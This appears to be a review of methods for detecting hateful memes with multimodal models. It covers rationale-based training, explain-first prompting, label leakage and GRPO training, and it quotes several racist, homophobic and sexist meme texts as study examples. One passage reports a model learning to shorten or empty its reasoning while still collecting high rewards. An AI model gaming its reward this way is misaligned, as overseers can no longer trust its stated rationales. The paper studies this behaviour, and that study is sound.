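Both systems depend on rationales written to fit a given label. Mr.Harm gives the larger model the true label, while ExplainHM gives it each possible label in turn. Either way, the label narrows the model's task. One meme in the Mr.Harm study shows a young woman biting her pet dog, with a text about getting an Asian boyfriend's family to accept her. Without the label, a model might just describe a silly photograph. A model that has to explain why the meme is harmful is more likely to connect "Asian" with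 the biting, and may arrive at the racist stereotype about eating dogs. That stereotype was probably already in its training data, but the label prompts the model to mention it.

Lin and colleagues call this abductive reasoning, working back from a known result to the explanation that best accounts for it. They expected the true label to reduce made-up content and filter out invalid rationales. The label is a weak filter because a rationale can support the right label for the wrong reason. One meme that ExplainHM got wrong shows a woman with the words "this sandwich maker doubles as an ironing board". The joke reduces her to household appliances, but LLaVA's argument for "harmful" was that the meme makes light of domestic violence. A student model like Mr.Harm trained on that text would learn the correct label along with a false explanation of the joke.

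LLaVA's argument for "harmless" is just as fluent. It describes the meme as a light-hearted comment on multitasking, in which the woman is lying on a sandwich maker that is also an ironing board. ExplainHM's trained judge classified the meme as harmless, so a user would have read this explanation.

Lin and colleagues noticed that when a meme's official label was wrong or disputable, LLaVA's argument for it tended to be vague. They took this as a sign that their method can cope with bad labels. But a weak argument isn't a reliable sign of a bad label, because LLaVA may only have misunderstood the meme. One harmful meme shows a boy with cotton candy and the words "you mean i don't have to pick it?!?", a racist joke about picking cotton. When prompted to argue that the meme was harmful, LLaVA wrote that it was harmless fun.

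The label can also leak to the classifier through the rationale. Mr.Harm prompts ChatGPT not to name the label, but a rationale about "harmful stereotypes" still reveals it. The student is never given rationales for test memes, so the leak doesn't distort Mr.Harm's test scores, but it makes the comparison with label-only training harder to interpret. Because the first stage teaches labels as well as reasons, the student may benefit simply from learning each label twice.

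Leakage is a bigger problem when the classifier reads rationales as input. If a team used the true labels to write rationales for its test memes, the classifier could score almost perfectly by checking which side each rationale takes, without looking at the meme. If the team used true labels only for the training rationales, the classifier would learn to trust rationales because they were always correct, then fail on new ones that are often wrong. ExplainHM avoids both problems by producing one argument that the meme is harmful and one that it is harmless for every meme, in training and in testing.

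### Interpretations written without the label

Another way to prevent leakage is to leave the label out of the prompt. Hee and Lee (2025), in *Demystifying Hateful Content*, do this in a system called IntMeme. A multimodal model, either mPLUG-Owl or InstructBLIP, receives a meme and writes a three-sentence interpretation of its message and any prejudice in it. One encoder, FLAVA, turns the picture and text of the meme into a vector M. A separate text encoder, RoBERTa, turns the interpretation into a vector I. A final layer calculates a score for each label from the two:

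O = Sigmoid(Wᵀ[M, I] + b)

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and W and b are values that the system learns in training.

Hee and Lee report accuracy and AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random hateful meme a higher score than a random harmless one. With interpretations from mPLUG-Owl, AUROC on Hateful Memes rose from 78.5 to 81.5. It rose by 1.2 points on MAMI and by 1.0 on Harm-C. Accuracy rose less, by 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 points respectively, and all three gains were within the variation between IntMeme's training runs.

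On Hateful Memes, a classifier given only the interpretation had an AUROC of 77.3, which was 1.2 points below the classifier given only the meme. The interpretations therefore contain most of the information FLAVA could use. They may not add any insight, though, because the prompt for each one included the meme's text and a description of the picture, which the interpretation could simply repeat.

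The second encoder also matters. When Hee and Lee fed the interpretation into FLAVA together with the meme, AUROC on Hateful Memes rose by 0.9 points, compared with 3.0 with two encoders. The two-encoder version both has more parameters and separates the texts more cleanly, and it is unclear from this experiment how much each difference contributes.

IntMeme can label a meme correctly even when the interpretation it receives is badly wrong. One meme shows a crowd with rainbow flags and a question about when the reader last saw "so many mentally ill people on a street", which insults LGBTQ+ people by calling them mentally ill. mPLUG-Owl's interpretation instead described the meme as being about people with mental illnesses in the community, and included criticism of the stigma against them. IntMeme still labelled the meme hateful, which FLAVA alone had failed to do. Hee and Lee used LIME,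 a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to the result, and found that "mentally", "mental" and "ill" in the interpretation contributed strongly. The interpretation may have helped the classifier just by repeating words that often occur in discussions of prejudice.

Three university students rated the interpretations of 150 hateful memes on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean rating was higher for clarity (3.78) than for accuracy (3.21) or helpfulness (3.15).

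### The successors of 2026

Recent systems have mostly added more arguments, more background knowledge or more training. *EVL-MCoT* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a multimodal model to write three explanations of why a meme is hateful and three of why it is benign. A classifier then combines all six with features of the picture. Having three explanations on each side is meant to reduce the effect of a faulty one.

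On Hateful Memes, accuracy was 75.9% with three explanations per side, 69.2% with one per side, and between 73% and 74% with three on one side and one on the other. The version with one per side is labelled "w/o CoT" (without chain-of-thought), but its classifier still reads two explanations for every meme. The experiment therefore shows that six explanations are better than two, but it doesn't show whether two are better than none. This is a serious gap because in ExplainHM, two arguments in a fixed order were worse than none on the same dataset.

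A debate system for Chinese memes scores much higher, but on a different dataset. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates*, had annotators write a harmful and a harmless interpretation of each of 7,042 Chinese memes. Their system, RIKE, first looks up slang and cultural references in a collection of 2,870 terms, such as "cài gǒu" (literally "vegetable dog"), which is slang for an unskilled person. A multimodal model then reads the meme, the definitions and the two opposing interpretations, and gives a label with a reason.

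Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 86.9% accurate with ordinary fine-tuning and 95.6% accurate with fine-tuning and the opposing interpretations. The definitions added another 0.1 points. Three other open models also gained between 10 and 17 points from the interpretations. Without fine-tuning, the interpretations were much less useful. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% for the 7B model and did not rise for the smaller 3B version.

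Label leakage could partly explain the 95.6% accuracy, which is surprisingly high for memes that the team itself describes as ambiguous and subjective. Reviewers rated the persuasiveness of the annotators' interpretations from 1 to 5. For harmful memes, the harmful interpretation averaged 4.79 and the harmless one 3.92. For harmless memes, the harmless interpretation averaged 4.71 and the harmful one 3.27. Some difference is natural because the correct interpretation is usually easier to defend. But if the annotators knew the official labels, they may also have written the correct interpretation more carefully. A fine-tuned model could then learn to pick the better-written text, which would fit the large gains after fine-tuning and the small ones before it.

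It is also unclear whether annotators or a model wrote the interpretations that the classifier received in the test. The equations use the same symbols for the annotators' texts and the classifier's input, but the discussion of individual cases mentions generated texts. If annotators wrote the test interpretations, RIKE's score depends on human-written texts that no platform would have for a new meme.

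*DR-HM* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) returns to Mr.Harm's approach of transferring a large model's knowledge to a smaller one. Closed models write and then refine a six-step analysis of each training meme, from identifying the people and objects to judging the harm. A small multimodal model learns from these analyses in two stages of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. It is then trained with a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to the same input against each other. The reward takes account of how common each label is, because Cheng and colleagues found that large models have more knowledge than small ones but are systematically biased in their labels.

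DR-HM is 84.7% accurate on Hateful Memes, the same accuracy Kiela and colleagues measured for trained human annotators. This is about nine points better than Mr.Harm and ExplainHM. But DR-HM's small model is newer and stronger than theirs and was also trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the analyses.

### Controls that would isolate the reasoning

Besides its reasoning, a rationale adds text and computation, often describes what is in the picture, and may hint at the label. To test whether the reasoning itself helps a classifier, researchers would have to remove it and keep the rest.

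Shuffling the rationales would test most directly whether the explanations cause the gain. Each meme would get a rationale written for a different meme with the same label, so the length, style and hints about the label would stay the same, but the text would no longer explain the meme. If a classifier trained on shuffled rationales did as well as one trained on the real ones, the explanations would not be the reason for the gain. Mr.Harm, ExplainHM, IntMeme, EVL-MCoT and RIKE were all published without such a test. Hee and Lee wrote 15 mismatched interpretations, but used them only to check that their human raters were paying attention.

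Replacing the rationales with plain captions of equal length would test whether a classifier needs an interpretation or just a good description of the picture. None of those five systems was tested against this control either. Lin and colleagues did test a version of Mr.Harm with a caption in place of the image features, and its macro-F1 on Hateful Memes fell only from 75.1 to 74.3. This changed only how the student received the image, since it still trained on ChatGPT's rationales. But the small drop suggests that a short description contains much of what the student uses, which makes the missing control more important.

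Giving a classifier arguments for only one side would show whether it benefits from comparing two views. Of the five, only ExplainHM includes this control, and its results are mixed. On Hateful Memes, the "harmful" argument alone lowered macro-F1 by almost four points compared with no rationale, while on Harm-C the "harmless" argument alone raised it by more than three. Yang and colleagues varied the number of arguments on each side but always kept at least one of each.

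### Labels alone against labels with rationales

In 2026, Saha and colleagues directly compared training with and without rationales, and training with rationales did worse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each of four benchmarks, once to output only a label and once to describe the meme, explain it and then give the label. To produce the rationales, three models each wrote an argument for the correct label, a filter removed any text that ended with the wrong label, and a fourth model merged the rest.

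| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Labels only | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 47.6 | 90.0 | 78.4 |
| Hateful Memes | 53.0 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| Harm-C | 34.7 | 74.2 | 38.3 |
| Harm-P | 43.3 | 66.0 | 54.3 |

These macro-F1 scores come from the table of results. The accompanying text gives different figures for label-only training: 88.4 on MuPHI, 78.0 on Harm-C and 74.5 on Harm-P. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, especially on Harm-P, where it is either 11.7 or 20.2 points. But label-only training scores higher on these three benchmarks in both sets of figures. Rationales helped only on Hateful Memes, by 1.5 points.

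The result on Harm-C looks like a failure of training, since even a classifier that always answers "harmless" would score slightly higher.

A model trained on rationales misclassified the banknote meme with the words "look like a million bucks". It correctly described the device as a printer, but interpreted the meme as a message of "financial empowerment" and labelled it benign. Saha and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a template for writing rationales but not how to make the relevant connection.

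This kind of training makes that likely. MuPHI's rationales average 115 words, and the label is a single word at the end. If every word counts equally, the label contributes less than 1% of the total penalty, so a model can greatly reduce the penalty by imitating the style of the rationales, even if it gets the label wrong. At test time, the model also bases its label on a rationale it has just written, so a mistake in the rationale can lead to a wrong label.

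The Mr.Harm experiments had already produced the same effect in 2023. Besides the two-stage version, Lin and colleagues trained students to output a rationale and a label together. Students that wrote the rationale first had macro-F1 scores of 59.3 on Hateful Memes, 56.2 on Harm-C and 56.7 on Harm-P, compared with 73.4, 81.4 and 88.2 for students trained on labels alone. Writing the label first was less damaging, with scores of 65.8, 81.5 and 63.3, but gave no real improvement on any of the three datasets. The same rationales helped when the student learned them in a separate first stage and then stopped writing them.

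The two studies are therefore compatible. Rationales helped modestly when the model learned from them before learning labels, but usually hurt when it had to produce both at once. Saha and colleagues' comparison does not include a version with Mr.Harm's two stages, so it can't show whether learning from rationales first would also help a newer model.

Their label-only scores also leave room for improvement. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 30 times as many parameters as Mr.Harm's student, yet after training on labels alone it scored 13 points lower on Hateful Memes and, by the table's figures, 22 points lower on Harm-P. Better fine-tuning might raise the scores of both its versions, though not necessarily by the same amount.

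## Does explaining before deciding make the verdict more accurate?

Fine-tuning a model to write a rationale and then a label usually gives worse labels than fine-tuning it on labels alone. A moderation team can also ask a model for a reason first without training it to give one. Researchers test whether this helps by running the same model on the same memes twice and changing only what comes before the label. The results conflict for models that haven't been fine-tuned, but models fine-tuned only on labels do better when they give the label straight away.

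### One model, with and without a reason first

Mei and colleagues tested the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. For the explain-first condition, they added an instruction to write out the thinking process before giving the label. Each cell below gives the macro-F1 for direct detection, followed by the macro-F1 for explaining first.

| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
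|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 53.1 → 52.5 | 61.1 → 58.7 | 58.6 → 52.6 |
| 7B, untrained | 59.8 → 65.9 | 63.4 → 63.9 | 65.2 → 59.4 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 71.9 → 62.3 | 77.9 → 69.2 | 74.3 → 63.2 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 75.0 → 74.5 | 78.1 → 72.8 | 75.6 → 68.3 |

Without fine-tuning, the 7B model scored about six points higher on Hateful Memes when it explained first, but about six points lower on PrideMM. The PrideMM test set has only 507 memes, so six points is about 30 memes, and some of the drop may be chance. The 3B model scored lower on all three collections when it explained first.

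After fine-tuning, direct detection scored higher in all six comparisons. The 7B model's lead on Hateful Memes was only half a point, which is too small to be meaningful, but the other five leads were between 5 and 11 points.

The fine-tuned models had been trained to output only a label, so their training had not covered writing an explanation first. Mei and colleagues therefore also trained models on full responses, using the model's own rationales that had ended in the correct label. Those models did worse than the label-trained ones, even when both had to explain first. Human-written rationales did not help either. A 7B model trained on them scored 72.2 on Hateful Memes when it explained first, compared with 74.1 for one trained on labels.

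Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same two models, but trained the explain-first version on background explanations followed by labels. Direct detection again scored higher on all three collections at both model sizes. On Hateful Memes, the 7B model scored 75.2 with direct detection and 70.9 when it explained first, while the 3B model scored 71.1 and 65.2. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to interference between two training goals, writing a good explanation and choosing the right label. That can't be the whole reason, because the fine-tuned models in the table above had only one training goal and still lost accuracy when they explained first.

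The two teams' scores for fine-tuned direct detection are within about two points of each other on every collection, but their scores for untrained models can differ by much more. On PrideMM, the untrained 7B model scored 65.2 in one study and 51.1 in the other, presumably because of the wording of the question and other details of the set-up. That gap is more than twice the largest effect of explaining first in the untrained rows of the table, so the results for fine-tuned models deserve more weight.

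### Larger systems that reason first

LoReHM uses retrieval and reflection, and U-CoT+ uses written guidelines, so both do much more than add an instruction. On Hateful Memes, Mei and colleagues list a macro-F1 of 65.6 for LoReHM, which uses a 34-billion-parameter model, and 72.4 for U-CoT+, which reasons with a 14-billion-parameter model. The best direct system in their comparison, RA-HMD, scored 80.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

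Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, built RA-HMD without any reasoning before the label. Training has two stages. In the first, the multimodal model learns to output "hateful" or "benign", while a small classifier learns to predict the same label from the model's internal representation of the meme. In the second, the large model stays fixed and only the small parts on top of it change. For each training meme, the system looks up one similar meme with the same label and one with the opposite label. It then minimises

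L = −log [ exp(sim(g, g⁺)) / (exp(sim(g, g⁺)) + exp(sim(g, g⁻))) ]

together with the ordinary classification penalty. Here g is the vector for the meme, g⁺ is the vector for the similar meme with the same label, and g⁻ is the vector for the one with the opposite label. The function sim is larger when two vectors point in more similar directions. The penalty is small when the meme is close to g⁺ and far from g⁻. This suits Hateful Memes well, since the dataset deliberately includes near-copies with opposite labels.

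In an earlier version of the paper, *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that RA-HMD reached 82.1% accuracy on Hateful Memes with the older Qwen2-VL-7B, compared with 78.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. RA-HMD's training therefore added about 3.5 percentage points, and the rest of its lead over the model without fine-tuning came from training on the labelled memes.

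RA-HMD learned from thousands of labelled memes and U-CoT+ from none, so the gap of almost eight points between them doesn't measure how much explaining first hurts performance. Compared with the 7B model with ordinary fine-tuning, U-CoT+ scored lower on Hateful Memes (72.4 vs. 75.0) and PrideMM (71.4 vs. 75.6) but higher on MAMI (79.9 vs. 78.1). A system that reasons first can evidently compete with a trained direct classifier on some material, though U-CoT+ needs two models and a set of written guidelines to do it.

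### Three prompts on seven models

Saha and colleagues tested six open models and GPT-5.5 on MuPHI and Hateful Memes with three prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked the model to state whether the meme is harmful or benign and to explain the mechanism of harm. In the step-by-step prompt, they asked it to describe the picture and text, then interpret them, then give the verdict. In the decomposition prompt, they asked it to describe the picture and the text separately before judging them together.

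Even the plain prompt asks for an explanation, so none of these is direct detection. That prompt mentions the label first, so a model that follows the wording will decide and then justify its decision. Comparing the plain and step-by-step prompts therefore partly tests the effect of giving the reason before the verdict rather than after it.

The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the six open models and separately for GPT-5.5.

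| Prompt | MuPHI, open models | MuPHI, GPT-5.5 | Hateful Memes, open models | Hateful Memes, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.4 | 81.1 | 54.5 | 71.7 |
| Step by step | 54.9 | 81.2 | 45.4 | 67.1 |
| Decomposition | 70.9 | 77.7 | 56.7 | 68.3 |

On Hateful Memes, the step-by-step prompt lowered the scores of six of the seven models. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 63.1, the best score of any open model with the plain prompt, to 40.6, the worst with the step-by-step prompt. Only LLaVA-NeXT improved, from 45.8 to 51.6. On MuPHI, the same prompt raised five of the seven scores, though GPT-5.5 gained only 0.1 points and InternVL3-8B lost more than 11 points.

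Decomposition helped all six open models on MuPHI but only three of them on Hateful Memes. On MuPHI, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 47.6 to 75.6. GPT-5.5 lost accuracy with decomposition on both collections.

The MuPHI test set has only 96 memes, so each one is worth about a percentage point of accuracy. GPT-5.5's drop of 3.4 points comes from seven changed answers. Decomposition corrected two of its mistakes and introduced five new ones, all on harmful memes. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that decomposition harms strong models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain of 28 points is far too large to explain by chance.

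Even the large gains may partly reflect the sample. Saha and colleagues also tested models on 457 pairs of MuPHI memes that share a picture but have opposite labels. With every prompt, the models labelled both memes correctly in at most 35% of the pairs. Even if a model got one meme right in each remaining pair, its accuracy would be only 67.5%. Macro-F1 can't be higher than accuracy when the classes are equal in size, so it could be at most 67.5 on these pairs. Yet two open models scored above 75 with decomposition on the 96 test memes. Those memes may be easier to tell apart, because the test set need not pair a harmful meme with the harmless one that shares its picture.

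The decomposition prompt also asks for the "cross-modal mechanism", while the plain and step-by-step prompts ask for the "cross-modal harm mechanism", which presumes that there is harm to explain. It also asks for the label as a 1 or a 0 on its own line, which makes the answer easier to extract. Part of decomposition's success could come from these differences rather than from describing the image and text separately. Adding "harm" back into the decomposition prompt would be an easy way to test the effect of the wording.

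### The opposite result on Hateful Memes

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning usually improves classification, in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. They tested nine models, without further training, on 2,000 test memes from Hateful Memes, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The models gave an explanation in both cases. Macro-F1 rose for seven of the nine models, and the average gain across all nine was 2.2 points. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct gained the most, from 57.3 to 63.6, and GPT-4.1 went from 70.0 to 71.9.

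The two models that lost points were Fanar-2-Oryx, which lost one, and Llama-4-Scout, which lost 3.5. Llama-4-Scout's scores deserve little trust. Its macro-F1 and its weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, can't both be right for this test set, because one class would need an F1 above 100, the maximum. Perhaps the team left out memes for which the model gave no usable answer.

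*Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported gains for five of six models. Those six are among the nine and have identical scores in both papers, so the two papers report one experiment.

The studies report opposite effects for the same two models. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, rose from 65.2 to 69.4 in the nine-model test but fell from 52.9 to 42.0 in Saha and colleagues' test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained six points on Hateful Memes from explaining first in Mei and colleagues' experiment, but lost almost ten from the step-by-step prompt in Saha and colleagues'.

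The wording of the question is a more likely cause of the gap in results than the different test memes, which can hardly account for a gap this large. The labels record whether a meme is hateful. Kmainasi and colleagues asked whether a meme was hateful, but Saha and colleagues asked whether it was harmful. A model that reasons at length about harm may find harm unrelated to hate, and its answer is then marked wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only "hateful" to "harmful" in the question.

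Some models' built-in thinking could also affect the comparison. If a model reasons internally whether or not the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, comparing the two prompts only shows the effect of asking for more reasoning. Kmainasi and colleagues switched off built-in thinking whenever they tested a model without step-by-step reasoning.

The same team also tested the nine models on ArMeme, a collection of Arabic memes with four labels: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other. Step-by-step reasoning raised macro-F1 by 7.9 points on average, with the largest gains in models that had barely managed the task without it. Llama-3.2-11B had labelled about 95% of the test items "not a meme", so almost any change would have helped. GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Scout, the two best models without reasoning, each lost between five and six points. These results fit a pattern in which reasoning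 helps models that do badly without it and does little for those that already do well. The pattern is weaker on Hateful Memes, where GPT-4.1 had the highest score without reasoning and still improved.

### Looking for harm and finding it

One explanation for the losses is that a model told to reason about harm tends to find it. The open models that Saha and colleagues tested flag too many memes as harmful. With the plain prompt on MuPHI, they caught 87.5% to 97.8% of the harmful memes but correctly labeled only 15% to 48% of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 tends to err in the other direction, labeling harmful memes as benign.

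The experiment by Kmainasi and colleagues suggests that reasoning pushes models further in this direction. They attribute the gains on the Hateful Memes dataset mainly to the models missing fewer hateful memes. For example, Llama-3.2-11B's macro-F1 rose from 54.7 to 59.2 with reasoning, while its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 60.0%. Its published scores imply that its F1 for hateful memes rose from about 34 to about 54, while its F1 for the others fell from about 76 to about 65. The model flagged more memes as hateful, so it caught more hateful memes but also raised more false alarms.

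A push towards "hateful" helps a model that has been too cautious about flagging memes and hurts one that already flags most of them, which could explain why the two studies differ. In the study by Saha and colleagues, five of the six open models had a macro-F1 below 50 on Hateful Memes with the step-by-step prompt. A score that low usually means that a model gives nearly the same answer every time, but we can't tell from macro-F1 which answer it is, so over-flagging is only a guess here.

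Two results also don't fit the explanation that step-by-step prompting makes models flag more memes. On MuPHI, the open models were already flagging too many memes, so the step-by-step prompt should have made their results worse, but four of the six improved. GPT-5.5 flagged fewer memes when it had to decompose them, and the share of harmful memes it caught fell from 72.9% to 64.6%.

### A wrong reason leads to a wrong verdict

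As with models trained on rationales, mistakes in the text can carry over into the label. GPT-5.4-mini rated between 70.8% and 95.8% of the open models' rationales on MuPHI as supporting the label the same model gave, depending on the model and the prompt. This consistency is desirable in an explanation, but it also means that a rationale that misidentifies the target or misses the joke will usually lead to a wrong verdict. In direct detection, the model can use what it has picked up about a meme without putting it into words.

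If this is what happens, models that write worse rationales should lose more by explaining first. The fine-tuned models fit this prediction. Mei and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate rationales against human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 10, and the fine-tuned 3B model scored 3.6 and the 7B model 5.0. Explaining first lowered macro-F1 across the three collections by an average of about 10 points for the 3B model and about 4 for the 7B model. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the average losses were about 7 and 3 points. But smaller models are worse at many things besides explanation, so comparing two sizes of one model can't show that worse rationales caused the larger losses.

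Fine-tuning on labels also improved the verdicts but not the rationales. The 7B model's macro-F1 for direct detection on Hateful Memes rose from 59.8 to 75.0, while its rationales scored 5.0 both before and after. The model had evidently learned something that helped it predict the labels but didn't appear in its rationales. This might be knowledge that is hard to put into words, or a shortcut such as the word "dishwasher". If it is a shortcut, it accounts for part of direct detection's lead on the benchmark, and explaining first could look worse there than it would on new memes.

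Untrained models have particular trouble identifying the type of attack a meme makes, such as mockery or dehumanisation. On Hateful Memes, explaining first raised the 7B model's score for identifying the group under attack from 60.2 to 64.5, but lowered its score for identifying the type of attack from 50.3 to 44.7. Mei and colleagues consider such errors one of the two main problems of explain-then-detect systems. The other is that rewarding only the final yes or no during training gives too weak a signal to teach a model to reason.

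The sexual meme is different because the extra steps allowed GPT-5.5 to reason its way from the right answer to the wrong one, using too narrow an idea of harm.

### Wrong labels

Hateful Memes contains many doubtful labels, so a model could reason well and still be marked wrong. Saha and colleagues suggest this may be why training for better reasoning on Hateful Memes transferred badly to other collections. The same explanation might also apply to the prompts, since step-by-step reasoning did better on MuPHI, which has cleaner labels.

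Random errors in the labels can't produce that result. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with the model's own. A model with true accuracy a will then have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

so any difference between two prompts shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Trained annotators disagreed with the official labels on 15.3% of the memes. If every disagreement were an error in the label, the factor would be about 0.69, and a true gain of six points would show up as about four. Random noise makes a helpful prompt look less helpful, but it doesn't make it look harmful.

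If annotators make systematic errors, such as consistently labeling certain hateful jokes as harmless, a model that reasons from a definition of hate will mark those jokes as hateful and be scored wrong each time. A fine-tuned model can learn the annotators' habits from the labels and repeat them, even if it can't justify them. That would help explain why direct detection does so well after fine-tuning. To check, someone would have to relabel the test memes on which the two methods disagree and see which method was right more often.

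### Knowledge that reasoning can't supply

Writing out the steps helps when a model has all the information it needs but fails to connect it. It helps much less when the model cannot recognise the person in the picture or interpret an unfamiliar slur in the caption. MuPHI was meant to contain only memes that can be understood without outside references, while many of those in Hateful Memes depend on them. For the six open models, decomposition raised scores by an average of 17.5 points on MuPHI and 2.2 on Hateful Memes.

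Experiments by Xu and colleagues gave similar results. Their system, ProKDA, first trains a model to reproduce background explanations of the memes and then trains it to output labels alone. On Hateful Memes, the 7B model scored 81.8 with this two-stage training and 75.2 with training on labels only, while the 3B model scored 76.0 and 71.1. When the models instead had to write the same background texts as rationales before each label, they scored 70.9 (7B) and 65.2 (3B), worse than with training on labels only.

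That is the strongest evidence that knowledge matters more than written steps, but it is confounded. The two-stage model had more training than the others and, like the student in Mr.Harm, received each label twice.

### Newer models

Many recent models reason before answering by default, but more general tests show that the extra reasoning doesn't always help. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares the same models with thinking on and off, on tasks that involve the letters in a text, such as recognising palindromes. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on tasks of this kind. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored above 99% on two of the tasks when given four examples. *SyntaxBench* attributes these results to variations that long reasoning introduces in the form of the answer, which do more harm than good on tasks a model has nearly mastered.

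That explanation fits memes poorly, since no untrained model is close to mastering Hateful Memes. A letter puzzle also has one undisputed answer, and solving it takes no knowledge of history or prejudice. The study is mainly a warning against assuming that a model trained to reason will do better on every task when it reasons.

Sun and colleagues tested the closed models GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro on multimodal hate speech, and adding their ARCADE debate improved the results of almost all the models they tried. A debate adds more than a rationale, so this doesn't test explaining first by itself. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these meme experiments, had the best score on both collections under every prompt that Saha and colleagues tried. On Hateful Memes, it did best with the plain prompt. These experiments don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may know more of the references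 and make fewer mistakes in their rationales.

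## Can training improve the explanation and the verdict together?

Fine-tuned models usually label memes less accurately when they have to explain first, and further fine-tuning on ready-made rationales has rarely helped. Several teams have instead tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own rationales and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The best of these systems label memes about as accurately as the strongest direct classifiers and write better rationales than before. It is much less clear whether the rationales cause the accuracy.

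### Learning from the model's own attempts

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given text word by word. In GRPO, nobody supplies the text. The model receives a training meme and writes a group of answers, each with a rationale and a verdict. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Saha and colleagues sampled 8 answers per meme and Kmainasi and colleagues sampled 16. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, its reward, and training compares that reward with the rest of the group:

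A_g = (r_g − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_g is the reward of answer g, G is the number of answers, std is the standard deviation, and A_g is the advantage of answer g. Suppose the model writes four answers about the truck meme that shows a woman, and three end in the correct label, "hateful". If a correct label gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

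The update makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words of the others less likely. To keep the steps small, training maximises

min(q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ratio q is the new probability of a word divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" holds it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Both teams set ε to 0.2, so training gains nothing by making a good answer's words more than 20% likelier in one round. The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

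### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves open

Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. If only the label is rewarded, a rationale based on the comparison of a woman to a dishwasher gets the same reward as one based on an objection to trucks, provided both end in "hateful". A random verdict is right half the time, so bad rationales are often rewarded. When all the answers to a meme give the same label, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that meme.

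Mei and colleagues tested this plain form of GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL, rewarding only the correct label and the correct format. The 7B model scored 74.5 on Hateful Memes, 76.8 on MAMI and 73.2 on PrideMM. It scored higher on all three (75.0, 78.1 and 75.6) when it was fine-tuned on labels in the ordinary way and answered directly. The 3B model also did worse with GRPO on all three. An LLM judge's rating of the 7B model's rationales rose only from 5.0 to 5.2 out of 10, and the rationales averaged only 28 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the yes-or-no task.

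In experiments by Kmainasi and colleagues, the model learned to shorten its reasoning or leave it empty while still receiving high rewards.

### Policy first, verdicts later

Mei and colleagues built ExPO-HM to fix this. It imitates the training of human moderators, who study a policy manual and learn to name violations. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the prompt contains the meme and a list of categories with one-line definitions. A human expert compiles this list once from the dataset's annotation guidelines. For Hateful Memes, it covers seven types of attack, such as mocking and exclusion, and five protected characteristics. At this stage, the model learns to output only the correct categories, without rationales.

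In the first half of the GRPO stage that follows, the model writes a rationale and then names the type of attack or the group under attack. In the second half, these questions alternate with the simpler question of whether the meme is hateful or benign. The model is much less likely to guess "dehumanising" correctly by luck than "hateful", so the reward depends more on the rationale's content. The model can also earn partial credit, but it loses some for naming too many categories. With this order, rationales in the yes-or-no task averaged 52 tokens instead of 28. Mei and colleagues found similar results with other schedules as long as the detailed questions came first.

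### A reward for decisive rationales

The last part of ExPO-HM is a reward based on conditional decision entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about its label once it has written the rationale:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ π(d | e, x) log π(d | e, x)

Here x is the meme with its prompt, e is the rationale, d is a possible label, and π is the probability that the model assigns to it. If one label has probability p and the other 1 − p, the expression becomes −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 when one label has all the probability and 0.69 when the labels are equally likely. Mei and colleagues reason that a good rationale should lead the model to assign high probability to the correct label, while a poor one should leave the probabilities closer to equal.

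The reward therefore depends on both the entropy H and whether the verdict is right, as Mei and colleagues set out in the conference version:

| Entropy | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| H ≤ a | w | −ρw |
| a < H < b | w(b − H)/(b − a) | w(H − a)/(b − a) |
| H ≥ b | 0 | w |

They set a = 0.1, b = 0.5, w = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25. With natural logarithms, that gives the following rewards:

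| Probability of the chosen label | Entropy | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 |

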